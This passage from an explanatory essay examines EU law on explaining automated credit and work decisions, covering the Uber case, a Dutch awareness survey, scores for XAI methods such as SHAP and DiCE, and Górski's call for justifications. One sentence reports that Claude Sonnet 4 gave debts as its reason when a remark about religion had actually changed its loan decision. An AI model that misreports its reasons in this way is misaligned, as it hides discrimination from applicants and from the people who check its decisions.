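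The Uber case concerned both poor explanations and whether the decisions could be automated at all. Article 22 restricts which decisions a computer may make alone, and even a perfect explanation does not make a prohibited one lawful. The events date from 2018 to 2022, so the fine came years too late to help a driver who needed the work. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, who, like the Houston teachers, had an organisation to help them use their right. In the drivers' case, a human rights group submitted the complaints.

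Adding a human reviewer, the obvious way for a company to avoid the ban, may not help much. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's 2025 consultation on human intervention drew attention to automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to the computer. A loan officer who approves every output of the model in a few seconds exercises no judgement, so our applicant would have good grounds to argue that the computer had decided alone.

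### How many people know their rights

These rights depend on people asking, and many don't know that they can. In April 2025, 1,480 adults completed a survey for the Dutch authority. PPC Land reports that 89% knew they could find out what an organisation does with their data, but 37% did not know of the right to human intervention in automated decisions. The same percentage believed in a right that the researchers had made up, "not to be treated by a computer". The participants came from a citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the survey, so the general public may know less.

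About 19% of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these people, 44% complained to the organisation, 39% did not complain at all, and 5%, or about 10 in every 1,000 respondents, contacted the regulator, which can fine the organisation. The most common reasons for not complaining were not knowing that they could (31%) and not knowing where or how (27%).

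People also have to suspect that a computer was involved. The survey described someone who had waited a long time for social housing and was never invited to a viewing, although others in the same position were. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause. The story was based on the real case of a man called Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage of selection. His request worked as the law intends, but he had no refusal letter to prompt it. BEUC's proposal that companies explain decisions without being asked would help people like him more than a better explanation method would.

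### Which methods fit the law

Companies that use black boxes still need a method for producing these explanations. Research gives them little guidance because most of it tests technical measures rather than whether a method would satisfy the law (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025). Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to fill this gap by scoring ten post-hoc methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*.

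They first decided which properties each part of the AI Act demands. For Article 86 these are faithfulness (naming all the features that influenced the output, and no others), robustness (giving stable explanations that are hard to manipulate) and simplicity (mentioning few features). They rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings within each of the three groups:

group score = Σ (λ × rating) / (5 × Σ λ)

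Here λ is 1 for a property that the law requires and 0.5 for one that it requires only partly. The overall score is the average of the three groups. DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals, got 1 for stability, which is required, and 4 for resisting manipulation, which is partly required. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / (5 × 1.5) = 0.40. Working through the published ratings in this way gives these results for four of the methods:

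| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The Act also requires developers to write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the companies that use the system. SHAP also came first for both duties, scoring 0.76 for the documentation and 0.84 for the instructions.

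The scores are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues got their first estimates from ChatGPT, then changed every one based on their own reading of the research. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's maximum score for faithfulness is especially hard to accept as a guide to what applicants need, because its values don't reliably show what paying off part of a debt would do.

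DiCE's score depends heavily on the stability requirement, where it gets the lowest rating because repeated runs produce different counterfactuals. Several different counterfactuals can help an applicant, though, since one of them may expose the false record. Without the stability requirement, DiCE's robustness would rise to 0.80 and its overall score would also be 0.80, level with SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings, but dropping a requirement is a larger change. The CJEU's remark about different data leading to a different result is another reason to rate counterfactuals higher, at least under the GDPR.

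If a bank uses a model that people can read directly, it can take both the weights and the counterfactuals from the model itself, so it doesn't have to show that a separate explanation method is faithful. On tabular data, where readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes, using one may be the easiest way to comply.

*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined other areas of law: data protection, product safety and liability, and company managers' duty to check that advice is plausible before relying on it. It found that each calls for explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short mainly in their correctness and in showing how confident one can be in an explanation. The second problem gets less attention, but it matters to a judge. If two runs of LIME score a missed payment at −7 and −5, a letter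 that states only "−7" leaves out the uncertainty.

### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski argues that the law should require a justification, so choosing a better explanation method doesn't solve the problem. Developers created these methods to find faults in their models. When researchers showed lawyers the output of LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it, since they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. A consumer who receives weights or attributions is likely to be at least as confused. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper but the consumer still can't act.

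The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and in Górski's view a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to say simply that the score decided the application.

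For our applicant, "debt: −6" would be a technical explanation. A justification might read: "Our records show that you missed a payment in March. Among our past borrowers, those with a missed payment defaulted twice as often at the same level of debt. Under our lending terms, we therefore count their debt double, and your income does not make up for it." The applicant could dispute the record, ask for the evidence about past borrowers or argue that one missed payment is weak evidence of whether they will repay. They could do none of this with the attribution alone. The attribution also doesn't explain why debt should count double, and no explanation method can, because that reason lies outside the model.

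A good justification, however, may not be the real reason for the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cited debts when a sentence about religion had changed its decision on a loan. A letter with that justification would formally meet Górski's standard, because it would contain facts, rules and an argument, but it would conceal discrimination. Like judges at sentencing, lenders also have so much discretion that they can easily find a plausible argument for refusal that is hard to refute.

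Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the applicant's data and the output of technical explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. This would make good letters easy to produce. It would also add another step at which the text could misstate what the decision model did, and the rules would catch only the errors their writers had foreseen.

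The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification alone should not be enough under the GDPR. The bank also needs a technical account that is faithful to the model, so that a regulator or court can check the letter against it, even if the applicant never reads the account. Górski partly accepts this. He thinks staff may use technical methods to find out what a system did and then put the results into a form consumers can use, but he rejects sending consumers the raw output.

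*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal and machine reasoning are so different that a right to an explanation reassures people but ultimately misleads them. This is a serious worry for a large neural network, where the bank may be unable to establish that its stated reasons match the computation. It applies much less to the loan formula, which doubles a debt after a missed payment for a reason the bank can state and defend. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, although mainly to help their own staff improve the models. A bank that uses a simpler model can check the letter to our applicant against the formula in a minute.
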